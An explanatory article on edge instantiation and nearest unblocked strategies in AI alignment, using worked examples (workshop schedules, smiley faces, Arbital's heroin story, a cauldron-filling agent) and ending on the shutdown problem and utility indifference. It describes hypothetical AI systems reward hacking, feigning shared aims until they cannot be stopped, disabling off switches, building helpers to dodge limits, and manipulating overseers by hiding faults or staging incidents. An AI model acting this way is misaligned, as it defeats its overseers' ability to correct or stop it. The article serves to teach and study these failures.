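# Edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategies: why patching a goal specification tends to fail

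## What the two problems are

Edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategy are two related problems in AI alignment, the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what their designers intend. Both arise when people give a goal to a machine that searches for the best way to meet it. In edge instantiation, the highest-scoring way to meet the goal tends to be an extreme case that the designers would not have meant. The nearest unblocked strategy problem appears once the designers forbid that case, and the search tends to settle on a close substitute that the prohibition misses. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, hypothesized that edge instantiation is "patch-resistant", meaning that it tends to persist when designers try to fix a bad goal one exception at a time.

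A goal specification defines success for a system. It can be a formula, a set of rules, a learned score or an instruction in plain English. An optimiser is any process that compares options by a score and favours the high-scoring ones, such as a route planner or a chess program. The option space is the set of all plans or outputs that the optimiser can consider, and it grows as the system becomes more capable. A patch is a prohibition, penalty or constraint that designers add to a goal specification after noticing a bad option.

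### The two claims stated exactly

Write X for the option space, F(x) for the score that the goal specification gives to an option x, and V(x) for how good that option really is by the designers' own lights. The optimiser returns

x∗ = argmax F(x), taken over all x in X,

where "argmax" means the option at which the score is highest. The edge instantiation claim is that, for most scores people could write down or teach, x∗ lies at an extreme of the option space, and V(x∗) is far below the value of the ordinary option that the designers pictured when they chose F. An extreme option need not be a bad one. The shortest route home is an extreme among routes, and if F and V were the same function, x∗ would be exactly what the designers wanted. The trouble comes from the gap between F and V, together with a search strong enough to find where the gap is wide.

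Designers can easily overlook that gap, because they test a score against the options they can think of. *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays about alignment, distinguishes the options the programmer thinks of from the options the AI will consider. The highest-scoring option the programmer thinks of may be good, while the highest-scoring option the AI considers is terrible. The same can happen when a system has few options during development and gains more afterwards.

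Now suppose the designers add a penalty P(x) that is large for the options they want to exclude and zero for the rest. The optimiser's new answer is

x′ = argmax [F(x) − P(x)].

The nearest unblocked strategy claim is that x′ tends to be the unpenalised option most similar to x∗. Whatever made x∗ score well usually makes similar options score well too, and the penalty doesn't remove that cause. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the process as a series of rounds. In round i the system has preferences Uᵢ and reaches a bad optimum Xᵢ, so the designers add a penalty Pᵢ and get new preferences Uᵢ₊₁. For a while the system behaves acceptably. Then its option space widens, and it reaches Xᵢ₊₁, which differs from Xᵢ by about the smallest change that avoids Pᵢ. The period of acceptable behaviour matters because designers could easily take it as proof that the patch worked.

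### A small example with numbers

For example, a workshop might have ten hours of machine time a day. It can spend x hours on chairs, which earn 3 points an hour, and y hours on tables, which earn 2. The chair line can run for at most eight hours. The owner asks a program to maximise 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 10 and x ≤ 8, with neither number negative. The program returns eight hours of chairs and two of tables, for a score of 28. This is a corner of the region of possible schedules, where the schedule reaches both limits. No schedule in the interior could be the best, because adding a little time on either product would raise its score.

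The owner had pictured a roughly even day, and eight hours on the chair line wears out her staff. She patches the specification by adding the constraint x ≤ 6. The answer moves to (6, 4), which scores 26 and lies exactly on the new limit. A penalty of 100 points whenever x exceeds 6 would have produced the same answer, because the old one would then score −72. When the workshop uses all ten hours, the score equals 20 + x, so each hour moved from chairs to tables lowers the score by one point. The program therefore moves only the two hours the patch requires, even if the owner wanted five and five.

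Now suppose the program also chooses z, the litres of used solvent that the workshop tips into the river, between 0 and 100. Each litre saves 0.01 points in disposal fees, so the score becomes 3x + 2y + 0.01z. The program sets z to 100, which raises the total from 26 to 27. If the owner counts each litre in the river as a loss of one point, this plan is worth 27 − 100 = −73 to her, while a plan with no dumping would have been worth 26. Dumping the solvent raises the program's score by one point and leaves her 99 points worse off. The program would do the same if each litre saved only 0.0001 points, because the formula doesn't include the harm.

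This is different from an ambiguous instruction, which leaves the outcome to chance. If the owner had asked for "some schedule that fits in the day", a helper might pick any of the 63 schedules in whole hours that satisfy the original limits. A random pick would be (8, 2) about once in 63 times, and most picks would look unremarkable. The maximiser picks (8, 2) every time. If a new machine removes the eight-hour limit, three more schedules become available. A random picker will rarely choose one of them, but the unpatched maximiser will switch straight to (10, 0), all chairs, for a score of 30.

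### Russell's remark about unconstrained variables

The solvent is an example of a problem that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, he wrote in a much-quoted sentence, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, he added, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to King Midas and the genie in the lamp. Russell was writing in a debate on the website Edge, where Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, had dismissed fears of a machine takeover as a kind of religious mythology.

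The word "often" matters here, because if the solvent had no effect on the workshop's score, the program would have no reason to choose 100 litres over none. Something has to connect the neglected variable to the ones that count, and in the example it was a tiny saving. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a more general connection, which is that everything people care about draws on the same limited resources.

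In their model, the world has L attributes, a human values all of them, and a robot's goal includes only some. Increasing any attribute uses part of a shared budget. Their first theorem holds that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute left out of its goal ends at its lowest possible level. If one of those attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering it slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute its goal does include, so the state would not be final.

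As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, that alone does not show that the human ends up worse off. Their second theorem gives the condition for harm, which is that for every level of human utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that endless gains in one attribute cannot make up for an endless fall in another. When the condition holds and the neglected attribute can fall far enough, pursuing any incomplete goal eventually drives human utility below any given level.

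They illustrate the model with a recommendation system whose designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but can put only two of these into the goal. The squares of the four quantities can sum to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimising only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. During optimisation, the total of all four rises before it falls, so an early check would have shown an improvement.

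A modest target looks like an obvious way out. If a factory only has to make 15 widgets, it seems to have little use for extreme measures. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that Russell's remark is not obviously true in such cases and then finds a different route to the same trouble. Give the system the score −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. In an uncertain world the expected score is

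−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

Ordinary competent work brings the second term to zero. The system can still reduce the first term, the variance, by making accidents ever rarer, through spare capacity, control over suppliers or the removal of people who might interfere. The variance is now the quantity that goes to an extreme. How far a system would really go depends on the drawbacks those measures have for it, which the formula leaves out.

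Uncertainty can also discourage extreme actions. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a post written in reply to Russell's remark, argues that extreme settings are likely only when the optimiser knows its environment perfectly. A very capable agent without such knowledge would hesitate before any irreversible step, since unknown physics or an unknown rival might make that step disastrous for its own goal. One commenter replied that the agent could go to extremes in gathering information, and another that a good telescope might take a decent chunk of the Earth's resources. The post concedes that such caution probably would not improve humanity's chances, because the agent might store human DNA and count our elimination as reversible. So the objection seems to give more reason to expect delay than to expect moderate outcomes.

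### When a patch should fail, and when it can hold

Nobody claims that every patch fails. Arbital lists three preconditions for expecting a near substitute to turn up each time.

Nearest unblocked strategies arise partly because the system searches for options by their consequences or by some other criterion. If X is blocked, the search may find a similar X′ that meets the same criterion. A machine that follows a fixed list of steps does not search, so deleting a step only leaves a gap.

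Another is a rich domain, meaning one with too many relevant options for anyone to list all the near substitutes for the forbidden one. If you forbid a machine to give people a particular drug, some other chemical or trick will very likely serve the same purpose. Noughts and crosses is not rich. If you forbid a program to play in the centre, you can check the other eight squares and see that none does almost the same strategic job, so the patch is complete.

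The remaining precondition is that the designers have not identified exactly what they value in the domain. Chess is too rich for anyone to list the good moves, but it does not meet this precondition, because the rules define exactly which final positions are wins. Programmers therefore do not need an endless series of patches about what counts as good play. This helps only if the program can reason well from final positions back to present moves. Arbital describes a hypothetical early chess program that is too weak to do this and keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If the programmers forbid that, it may well start moving the queen to the left edge.

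Outside games, it is hard to state exactly what is valuable. Arbital's example is the word "poisonous", which sounds like one simple property but covers a highly irregular region of the space of possible molecules. The instruction "Do this, but not in a worthless way" has the same defect. It would rule out every bad option if the system already had the designers' full concept of "worthless", but a handful of labelled examples is unlikely to convey that concept. Russell similarly writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can specify objectives completely on a simulated chessboard but have very little chance of doing so in the real world. Medical treatment is one of his examples in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), because the preferences of patients, families, doctors and insurers are not known at the outset.

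By this standard the workshop is a toy example. It involves a search, but the owner can see every combination of chairs and tables on a sheet of graph paper, and once she knows she wants five of each, she can simply say so. The example shows why an answer ends up right at the limit a patch sets, but it can't show that the patches never end, since that depends on how rich the space of options is and how hard it is to state what we value.

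Researchers also disagree about whether anyone will build systems that meet the search condition. In the comments under Arbital's article, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that a maximiser with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", so he thought it unlikely that anyone would build one. He read the problem as an argument against that kind of design. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced systems will take the maximum of anything over a rich space. He expected that such systems would, including the design Christiano favoured, in which an agent takes the actions its overseer would approve of.

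### Three terms from machine learning

That dispute depends partly on how engineers make AI systems, which today is mostly by training them. A neural network is a large formula whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers usually set these by gradient descent. The training program works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the network's error on some examples, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error and η for the size of the step. The procedure gradually improves one network and never searches all possible networks for the best one.

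In reinforcement learning (RL), a system attempts a task and receives a score called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Russell gives the standard definition, in which the system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. When the policy is a neural network, it is commonly adjusted by gradient descent.

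Reward hacking is earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could cover its camera. In the notation above, the reward corresponds to F and the intended task to V, so a reward hack is an option that scores well on F and badly on V. Reinforcement learning differs from the bare argmax in that it can strengthen only what the system tries, so a flaw in the reward may go unused until an attempt happens to exploit it.

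## The machine told to make people smile

People told stories about badly worded wishes long before there were computers. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about learning machines by retelling "The Monkey's Paw", a tale by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from the factory where his son works soon arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation.

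Wiener thought industry could produce the same kind of result. If a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, he wrote, unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. He worried especially about speed, because people may not understand what a fast machine is doing until it is too late to intervene.

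### Hibbard's proposal

The example that shaped the modern discussion began as a plan for making machines safe. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin argued against controlling intelligent machines with laws, because laws are always ambiguous and he feared "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for all humans.

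In his plan, fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as their basic values. Human happiness would reinforce whatever a complex machine had just done, and unhappiness would discourage it.

Hibbard himself saw one of the dangers, a case of edge instantiation, though he didn't call it that. He warned against reducing these values to a single number such as average happiness, because that might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. If seven people score 10 for happiness and three score 2, the average is 7.6, and it rises to 10 when the three die.

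In an email of May 2003, Yudkowsky wrote that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would also satisfy Hibbard's goal. Hibbard (2003) quoted and answered the email in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) replaced the mannequins with tiny smiley faces covering the solar system. In a 2006 draft of a book chapter, the faces were molecular in size and filled the galaxy.

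### Why the smallest faces win

The goal doesn't specify a size for the faces, but the score counts them and each one uses up matter, so the machine makes them small. With M kilograms of matter and m kilograms per face, it can make M/m faces, so the score rises whenever m falls. A tonne of matter is enough for 20 people of 50 kilograms each, 20,000 smiling badges of 50 grams, or, if a face can weigh a billionth of a gram, 10¹⁵ faces. The shrinking stops only at the smallest object that the machine's learned recogniser still classifies as a smile. As *Edge instantiation* explains, the plan that makes the most faces also sets the size of each one to an extremely small value.

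The argument applies whenever a goal counts something that can be produced by rearranging matter. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagined an all-powerful genie that enforces the rule "maximise pleasure" exactly. The genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible.

### The argument between Hibbard and Yudkowsky

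Hibbard thought the smiley-face scenario contradicted itself. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he wrote that it needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Many readers probably share this reaction, and a later essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, describes it as the majority lay opinion.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued the point in public emails in June 2006. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which tiny molecular pictures would certainly not fool. Yudkowsky (2006) replied in the same thread that nobody gives the AI its code to check against what the programmers meant, because the AI is that code. He argued that nobody would correct a young AI about molecular smileys, because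 it couldn't yet make them, and that correction would come too late once it could.

In his email of 12 June (2006), Yudkowsky separates two abilities that Hibbard's objection treats as one. A machine can tell two things apart and still put both in the category it values. Suppose engineers train a recogniser on three human smiles labelled good and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labelled bad. The rules "human smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all fifteen labels. They give different results only when the machine meets a smiley, and by then the training is over. More computing power doesn't help, because nothing in the new pictures shows which rule the engineers had in mind.

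The engineers could patch the learned goal by adding smileys to the bad examples, and Hibbard was right that even a simple network can learn that distinction. But the patch covers only the case that someone has named, so the mannequins of 2003 would need their own labels.

Hibbard's better answer was to keep the recogniser learning. In a design he published in 2004, one set of processes learns to recognise humans and their happiness, with agreement from humans as its reward. Another set learns how to act, with human happiness as its reward. In an email of 15 June 2006, Hibbard argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind will classify as humans do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them, and that people agree almost unanimously that a smiley is not a human. Yudkowsky had already objected that tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement. Continual learning removes the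 weakness of a recogniser that engineers freeze early on, but the machine still has to learn from examples what counts as a human agreeing.

In the 2003 exchange, Hibbard had appealed to how people grow up. A baby first loves its mother for simple things such as warmth, milk and smiles, he argued, and these grow into a rich set of values about her. He wrote that he enjoyed hearing happiness in his wife's voice and never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This shows that simple rewards can lead to rich values in humans. The dispute was over whether they would do so in a machine that learns differently.

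Hibbard later found a fault in his own design. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he wrote that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument but now called it moot. The error he conceded is harder to dismiss than the smileys, because it can occur even when the machine correctly recognises real people as satisfied.

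To remedy this, Hibbard proposes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) to judge outcomes at one time from the viewpoint of humans at another. If the judges are people as they were before the machine altered them, the machine gains nothing merely by altering them. He also notes there that Bostrom calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation".

### Bostrom's chain of patches

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the term "perverse instantiation" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us* explains it as an AI satisfying its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. In Bostrom's main example, as summarised by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the programmers ask the AI to make people smile, and it paralyses their facial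 muscles into permanent beaming smiles. They change the goal to "make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles", so the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles, which produces the same permanent smiles.

The programmers then give up on smiles and ask the AI to make them happy. It puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. Changing the goal this way is more than a patch, since the new goal is much closer to what the programmers care about. Even so, the AI's new plan is nearly the same as the old one, with the electrodes moved to another part of the brain.

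Bostrom answered objections like Hibbard's by saying that the AI may well understand what the programmers meant, but its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what they meant. It might use its understanding to pretend to share their aims until they can no longer stop it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post about the chapter, was not convinced. He proposed the instruction to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. He argued that if an AI can't understand the second half, there is no reason to think it can understand "make 10 paperclips". That seems right for a machine that takes its whole goal from a sentence it understands. It is less convincing when programmers have to write the scoring rule themselves, because counting paperclips is much easier than defining an undisturbed world.

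### From one term to two

Perverse instantiation is a broad category that includes the £200 in "The Monkey's Paw", even though the sum is exactly what the man asked for and isn't extreme. Yudkowsky's Arbital pages of 2015 and 2016 narrowed the idea in stages. An unforeseen maximum is a perverse instantiation that the programmers failed to consider, and edge instantiation adds the prediction that it will be extreme.

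Nearest unblocked strategy concerns the patches that follow, and Bostrom's example contains both problems. The permanently frozen smile is an extreme way to produce smiles, and brain stimulation is the nearest substitute once the programmers have forbidden manipulating the facial muscles. Separate names are useful because a single bad result can illustrate edge instantiation, but only a series of patches can show whether near substitutes keep appearing.

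### The heroin story

Arbital has a much longer version, about an AI whose score measures happiness in human brains. At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. The problems start after the programmers, encouraged by these results, improve it and add computing power.

| The AI's plan | How it came within reach | The programmers' patch |
|---|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI has more computing power and understands the world better | A penalty of 100 points whenever the AI administers heroin |
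| Give people cocaine | The AI becomes slightly smarter | Penalties for every drug on the current list of prohibited drugs |
| Research a new happiness drug | The AI becomes slightly smarter again, and the drug is on no list | A penalty for forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug |
| Build an outside machine that gives people heroin | The last patch covers only the AI's own actions | A penalty for any machine that forcibly gives people heroin |
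| Pay humans to give people heroin | The last patch covers only machines | A penalty for giving people happiness drugs against their will, with an exception for the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals |
| Run advertisements for heroin | The last patch covers only involuntary use | A penalty of 100 points for AIs that persuade people to use drugs |
| Alter brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies | The AI becomes much more capable | None, because the programmers can no longer edit the AI against its will |

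Nothing in the story ties the outside machine, the paid humans or the advertisements to a gain in the AI's ability. The AI could presumably have paid people earlier, but giving the drug directly scored higher. Suppose giving heroin directly scores 90, paying helpers scores 85 and telling jokes scores 10. A penalty of 100 reduces the direct plan to −10, and paying helpers becomes the best plan. The AI returns to jokes only when penalties have pushed every other available plan below 10. This happens after the ban on persuasion, when the AI goes back to helping landladies and all seems well.

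The machine then becomes capable enough to carry out a plan that no penalty covers. If altering brains is worth 500 points, the machine chooses it immediately. Even a penalty of 100 would not stop it, since the plan would still score 400, far more than 10.

### Why early good behaviour proves little

A period of good behavior is poor evidence that an AI's goal is sound, because an AI with a bad goal also behaves well as long as helping in ordinary ways is its best plan. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky uses the term "context change problem" for the shift in behavior that comes with new options.

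The programmers learn little from their tests while the AI has no dangerous options. Suppose they think their AI is equally likely to have a good goal or a bad one. An AI with a good goal will certainly pass, and one with a bad goal will pass with 99% probability because it can't yet do anything dangerous. A pass therefore lowers the probability of a bad goal only from 50% to 0.99/1.99, or about 49.7%. If the dangerous options were available, and an AI with a bad goal would refrain from using them only 10% of the time, a pass would lower the probability to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. A test is informative only to the extent that a bad goal would lead to different behaviour.

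The failures in the story are much stronger evidence about whether the AI's score is right than the quiet periods are. A plan to give people heroin shows that the score measures the wrong thing. The programmers treat each such plan as a missing exception, so they keep the score and add to the list of exceptions.

### What the story assumes

Arbital's story assumes the programmers are lucky in several ways. They succeed in giving the AI a goal about human happiness, and they word it narrowly enough that the AI doesn't simply build the tiniest brains that can be happy. They also notice each drug plan before anyone is hurt, either because they can inspect the AI's thinking or because it checks its plans with them. Until the end, the AI doesn't deceive them or stop them from editing its goal. Arbital accepts that the ending might not be fatal if the AI kept checking its plans and accepting corrections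 indefinitely, but advises against relying on this.

Other assumptions in the story make the outcome worse. The AI always pursues the highest score, and the programmers keep adding exceptions to a goal that has failed six times. The AI also never learns why the programmers objected, because each penalty only changes the score for the plans it names. A human assistant told "no heroin" and "no cocaine" would probably not suggest inventing a third drug, and research on conservative concepts looks for ways to make a machine generalise as cautiously.

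## The agent told to fill a cauldron, and its off switch

The AI in the heroin story had a sweeping goal, human happiness. Filling a cauldron with water looks much safer because it is a small job with an obvious end. The example comes from a 1797 poem by Goethe. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026) retells it, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, finds that he can't stop it, and attacks it with an axe. In the 1940 Disney film *Fantasia*, the apprentice is Mickey Mouse. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told Nautilus that the film shows the danger of AI better than the Terminator films, because the broom never rebels and only does its task too well.

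### Four ways to ask for a full cauldron

*Edge instantiation* describes several ways of telling an artificial agent to fill a cauldron. In each case, the person giving the order imagines the agent pouring in about four buckets of water and then shutting itself down.

The crudest goal specification is a score that rises with the amount of water in contact with the inside of the cauldron. Spilled water still counts as long as it is connected to the water inside. The agent floods the workshop because 4,000 buckets score higher than four.

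Suppose the designers anticipate this and forbid the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. Four ten-litre buckets hold 40 kilograms of water, so the ordinary plan is still allowed. But the agent uses its 50 kilograms to build a helper, the helper builds more helpers, and together they flood the workshop. The limit covers only the agent's own movements, much as one penalty in the heroin story covered only drugs the AI administered itself.

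The designers might then blame the score's lack of a ceiling and write an all-or-nothing goal, worth 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. However, the agent can't be certain of any outcome, so it maximises its expected score, which here is the probability of success. Four buckets might give a probability of 99.9%, since the cauldron could leak or somebody could take water out. A crowd of helpers refilling it for ever might give 99.99%, so the agent chooses the helpers and still floods the workshop. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, adds that the broom might pour more in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

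The owner values these two plans very differently. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky sketches what a person's real score might include. A full cauldron is worth 1 point, a flooded workshop −10, a death −1,000 or worse, and a funny outcome 0.2. On that scale the four-bucket plan is worth 0.999, and the flood is worth 0.9999 − 10, or about −9. Choosing the flood raises the agent's own score by 0.0009 points and lowers the owner's by about 10.

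If a small penalty for effort takes 0.001 points from the agent for every bucket, four buckets are still worth carrying, but the penalty for any more would exceed the 0.0009 points they could gain. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to find water that doesn't come in buckets, such as from a burst pipe.

The designers could also stop asking for the best plan. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option above a threshold, in this case any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. The four-bucket plan and the flood both pass, so the choice between them depends on how the agent comes up with plans. *Edge instantiation* describes a case in which the part of the program that suggests plans also tries to use as little disk space as possible. "Keep pouring" is a shorter program than "pour four buckets, check the level and shut down safely", so the flood might be the first plan it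 suggests, and the satisficer would accept it.

A satisficer may also build helpers that aren't satisficers, because handing the job to a machine that maximises the probability of a full cauldron is an easy way to pass the threshold. These arguments show that a satisficer can go wrong, but not how often it would. A designer who could inspect every stage of the program and found no hidden maximiser would have much less to fear. Soares argues that if you can't track what the parts are optimising, a safe overall goal may not help. Some researchers prefer quantilizers, which pick at random from the better-scoring part of a set of ordinary plans.

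### The frame problem

All four versions leave out what the owner took for granted. She wanted the floor dry, the doors on their hinges and her neighbours alive, but she didn't say so because no human helper would have needed telling. There are far too many of these background constraints for anyone to write down.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named a related difficulty the "frame problem" in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted a program to work out the results of actions by logical proof. Suppose you tell such a program that a block is red and that pushing a block changes its position. The program can prove that a pushed block has moved but not that it is still red, because you haven't stated that pushing leaves colour unchanged. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts about a room, you might need up to 100,000 such statements.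 Logicians later found compact ways to state that facts persist unless an action changes them.

In a looser sense, the owner of the cauldron has a frame problem too, since she can't list everything that should stay unchanged. But her problem is about values, while McCarthy and Hayes were concerned with prediction. The agent may correctly predict that the floor will be wet, but its score doesn't include the floor. A compact rule that everything should stay as it is wouldn't solve this, because even filling the cauldron lowers the water in the well, wets the bucket and uses some of the agent's power.

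### Penalties for side effects

The designers could instead ask the agent to change as little as possible while filling the cauldron. The score becomes 1 − Impact if the cauldron is full and 0 − Impact if it is empty, where Impact measures everything else the agent has changed. The advantage over a list of prohibitions is that the designers don't have to foresee each kind of damage, though they do have to define Impact.

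In the 2016 talk, Yudkowsky tries two definitions and shows that both fail. The simpler one counts how many things in the agent's model of the world an action disturbs. It fails once the agent learns about gravity, because moving a hand slightly disturbs the Moon and everything else that gravity affects. Every action then gets the same penalty, so the penalty no longer guides the agent's choices.

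His other definition compares the world after an action a with the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing, written Ø:

Impact(a) = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(Ø)‖

Here xᵢ is one feature of the world, such as the position of a particle, and the formula adds up how far the action shifts each feature. Gravity is no longer a problem, because tiny shifts now count for very little. But an agent that cures a patient's cancer could reduce its penalty by making sure the patient still dies, which keeps the death rate where it would have been. It could also exploit chaos. If any action completely changes next year's weather, every molecule of air will end up somewhere else, so the agent might as well put the molecules wherever it likes. Or it could make everything within its reach look as though it had done nothing, which might include deceiving people.

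Later researchers measured what an agent makes impossible instead of what it moves. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind penalise an agent for losing access to states of the world that it could otherwise have reached. For each state s, the penalty takes

max(0, R(b, s) − R(c, s))

and averages this over all states. R measures how easily the agent can get to s, c is the current state, and b is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Moving a vase to another shelf costs little, because the agent can move it back. Breaking the vase costs a lot, because every state with an intact vase is now out of reach.

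The group tested this in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one of them, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a fall that will break it, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had done nothing from the start, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. This is the same problem as in the cancer patient example. The group removed the incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, so that the rescued vase became part of the baseline.

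*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, proposes a penalty based on a set of other goals instead of a set of states. The penalty grows with how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing. It counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from gathering power it doesn't need.

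Both methods measure what the agent itself can do, which leaves a loophole much like the one in the 50-kilogram limit. Suppose the agent builds a helper. The helper then works whether or not the agent acts, so a step-by-step comparison doesn't penalize the agent for the helper's work. It penalizes only the step of building the helper, and the agent can keep that penalty low by building one that leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged. The gridworld results show that a general penalty can prevent damage nobody listed, but they come from worlds so small that a researcher can see everything that changed, which the owner of a real workshop can't do.

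### Why an off switch is hard to protect

These failures would matter less with a working off switch, because the apprentice could stop the broom at the first puddle and write a better goal. According to *The Shutdown Problem*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, this requires an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

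The cauldron agent fails the middle requirement even though the switch isn't part of its score. Suppose it assigns a 5% chance to a nervous owner turning it off before the cauldron is full. Its probability of success is then about 0.949, and disabling the switch raises that back to 0.999. That gain is more than fifty times what it could get by flooding the workshop, and it gives the agent a reason to disable the switch even if it has no fear of death. Almost any goal gives an agent a similar reason, because an agent can do little to achieve its goal once it is off.

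Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue against the obvious patch of adding penalties for blocking the switch, deceiving the programmers and so on. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. They argue that penalties don't make an agent corrigible because it still benefits if the programmers believe something false about its goal. A penalty for deception only gives it a reason to look for "exotic ways" of influencing them that don't meet the definition of deception. The paper compares this patch to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Soares later wrote that you shouldn't run code that would try to resist shutdown, even if you are convinced the attempt would fail.

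It is also hard to specify what the penalty should cover. Soares and colleagues formally define one kind of manipulation as an action that does worse by the agent's normal goal but makes the programmers less likely to press the button. They point out that this definition also covers an agent that honestly reassures the programmers by taking extra trouble to make its helpers obey shutdown commands. Other kinds of manipulation don't fit the definition. If a designer forbids everything that affects the programmers' decision, the agent can't report its own faults. Forbidding only false statements would still let the agent mislead the programmers with true ones.

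This patch also has to work the first time. If a designer forbids heroin and the AI proposes cocaine, the designer can add another penalty. But an agent that is forbidden to cut the wire to its switch, and finds another way to disable it, may also refuse the next penalty. *Edge instantiation* and its companion articles predict that one patch after another will fail, but here the designer may get only one attempt.

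This is mostly an argument about hypothetical agents, although *Towards shutdownable agents* cites several studies in which leading AI models resisted shutdown in toy settings.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the general argument that agents will resist shutdown needs more support than it usually gets. An agent may have many goals, and respect for human wishes could be one of them. His example is a dog that would rather eat the foul thing it has found but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people should also take a request to shut down as a sign that carrying on may do harm. This seems right for agents that care about people to some degree, and Thorstad asks those who expect resistance to explain why future agents wouldn't care. The cauldron agent doesn't care about people because its score doesn't include them.

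### Making the agent indifferent

One could try to remove an AI's reason for protecting its off switch instead of penalising the ways to protect it. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a human guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. An AI that expected to do badly in an explosion would try to take control of the detonator. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function, the score it assigns to each possible outcome, so that the AI values being blown up and carrying on equally. It would then have no reason to interfere.

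Soares and colleagues apply the idea to a shutdown button. They combine a normal score U_N, for the job, with a shutdown score U_S, which rewards switching off. The agent uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. The agent will shut down once somebody presses the button, but before that it has an interest in which score applies.

For example, suppose the job is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can leave the button alone, or it can give up one point's worth of work to change that chance. Hiding a fault lowers the chance to 10%, and staging an alarming incident raises it to 90%. The best action depends on how many points the agent gets for shutting down.

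| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide a fault | Stage an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
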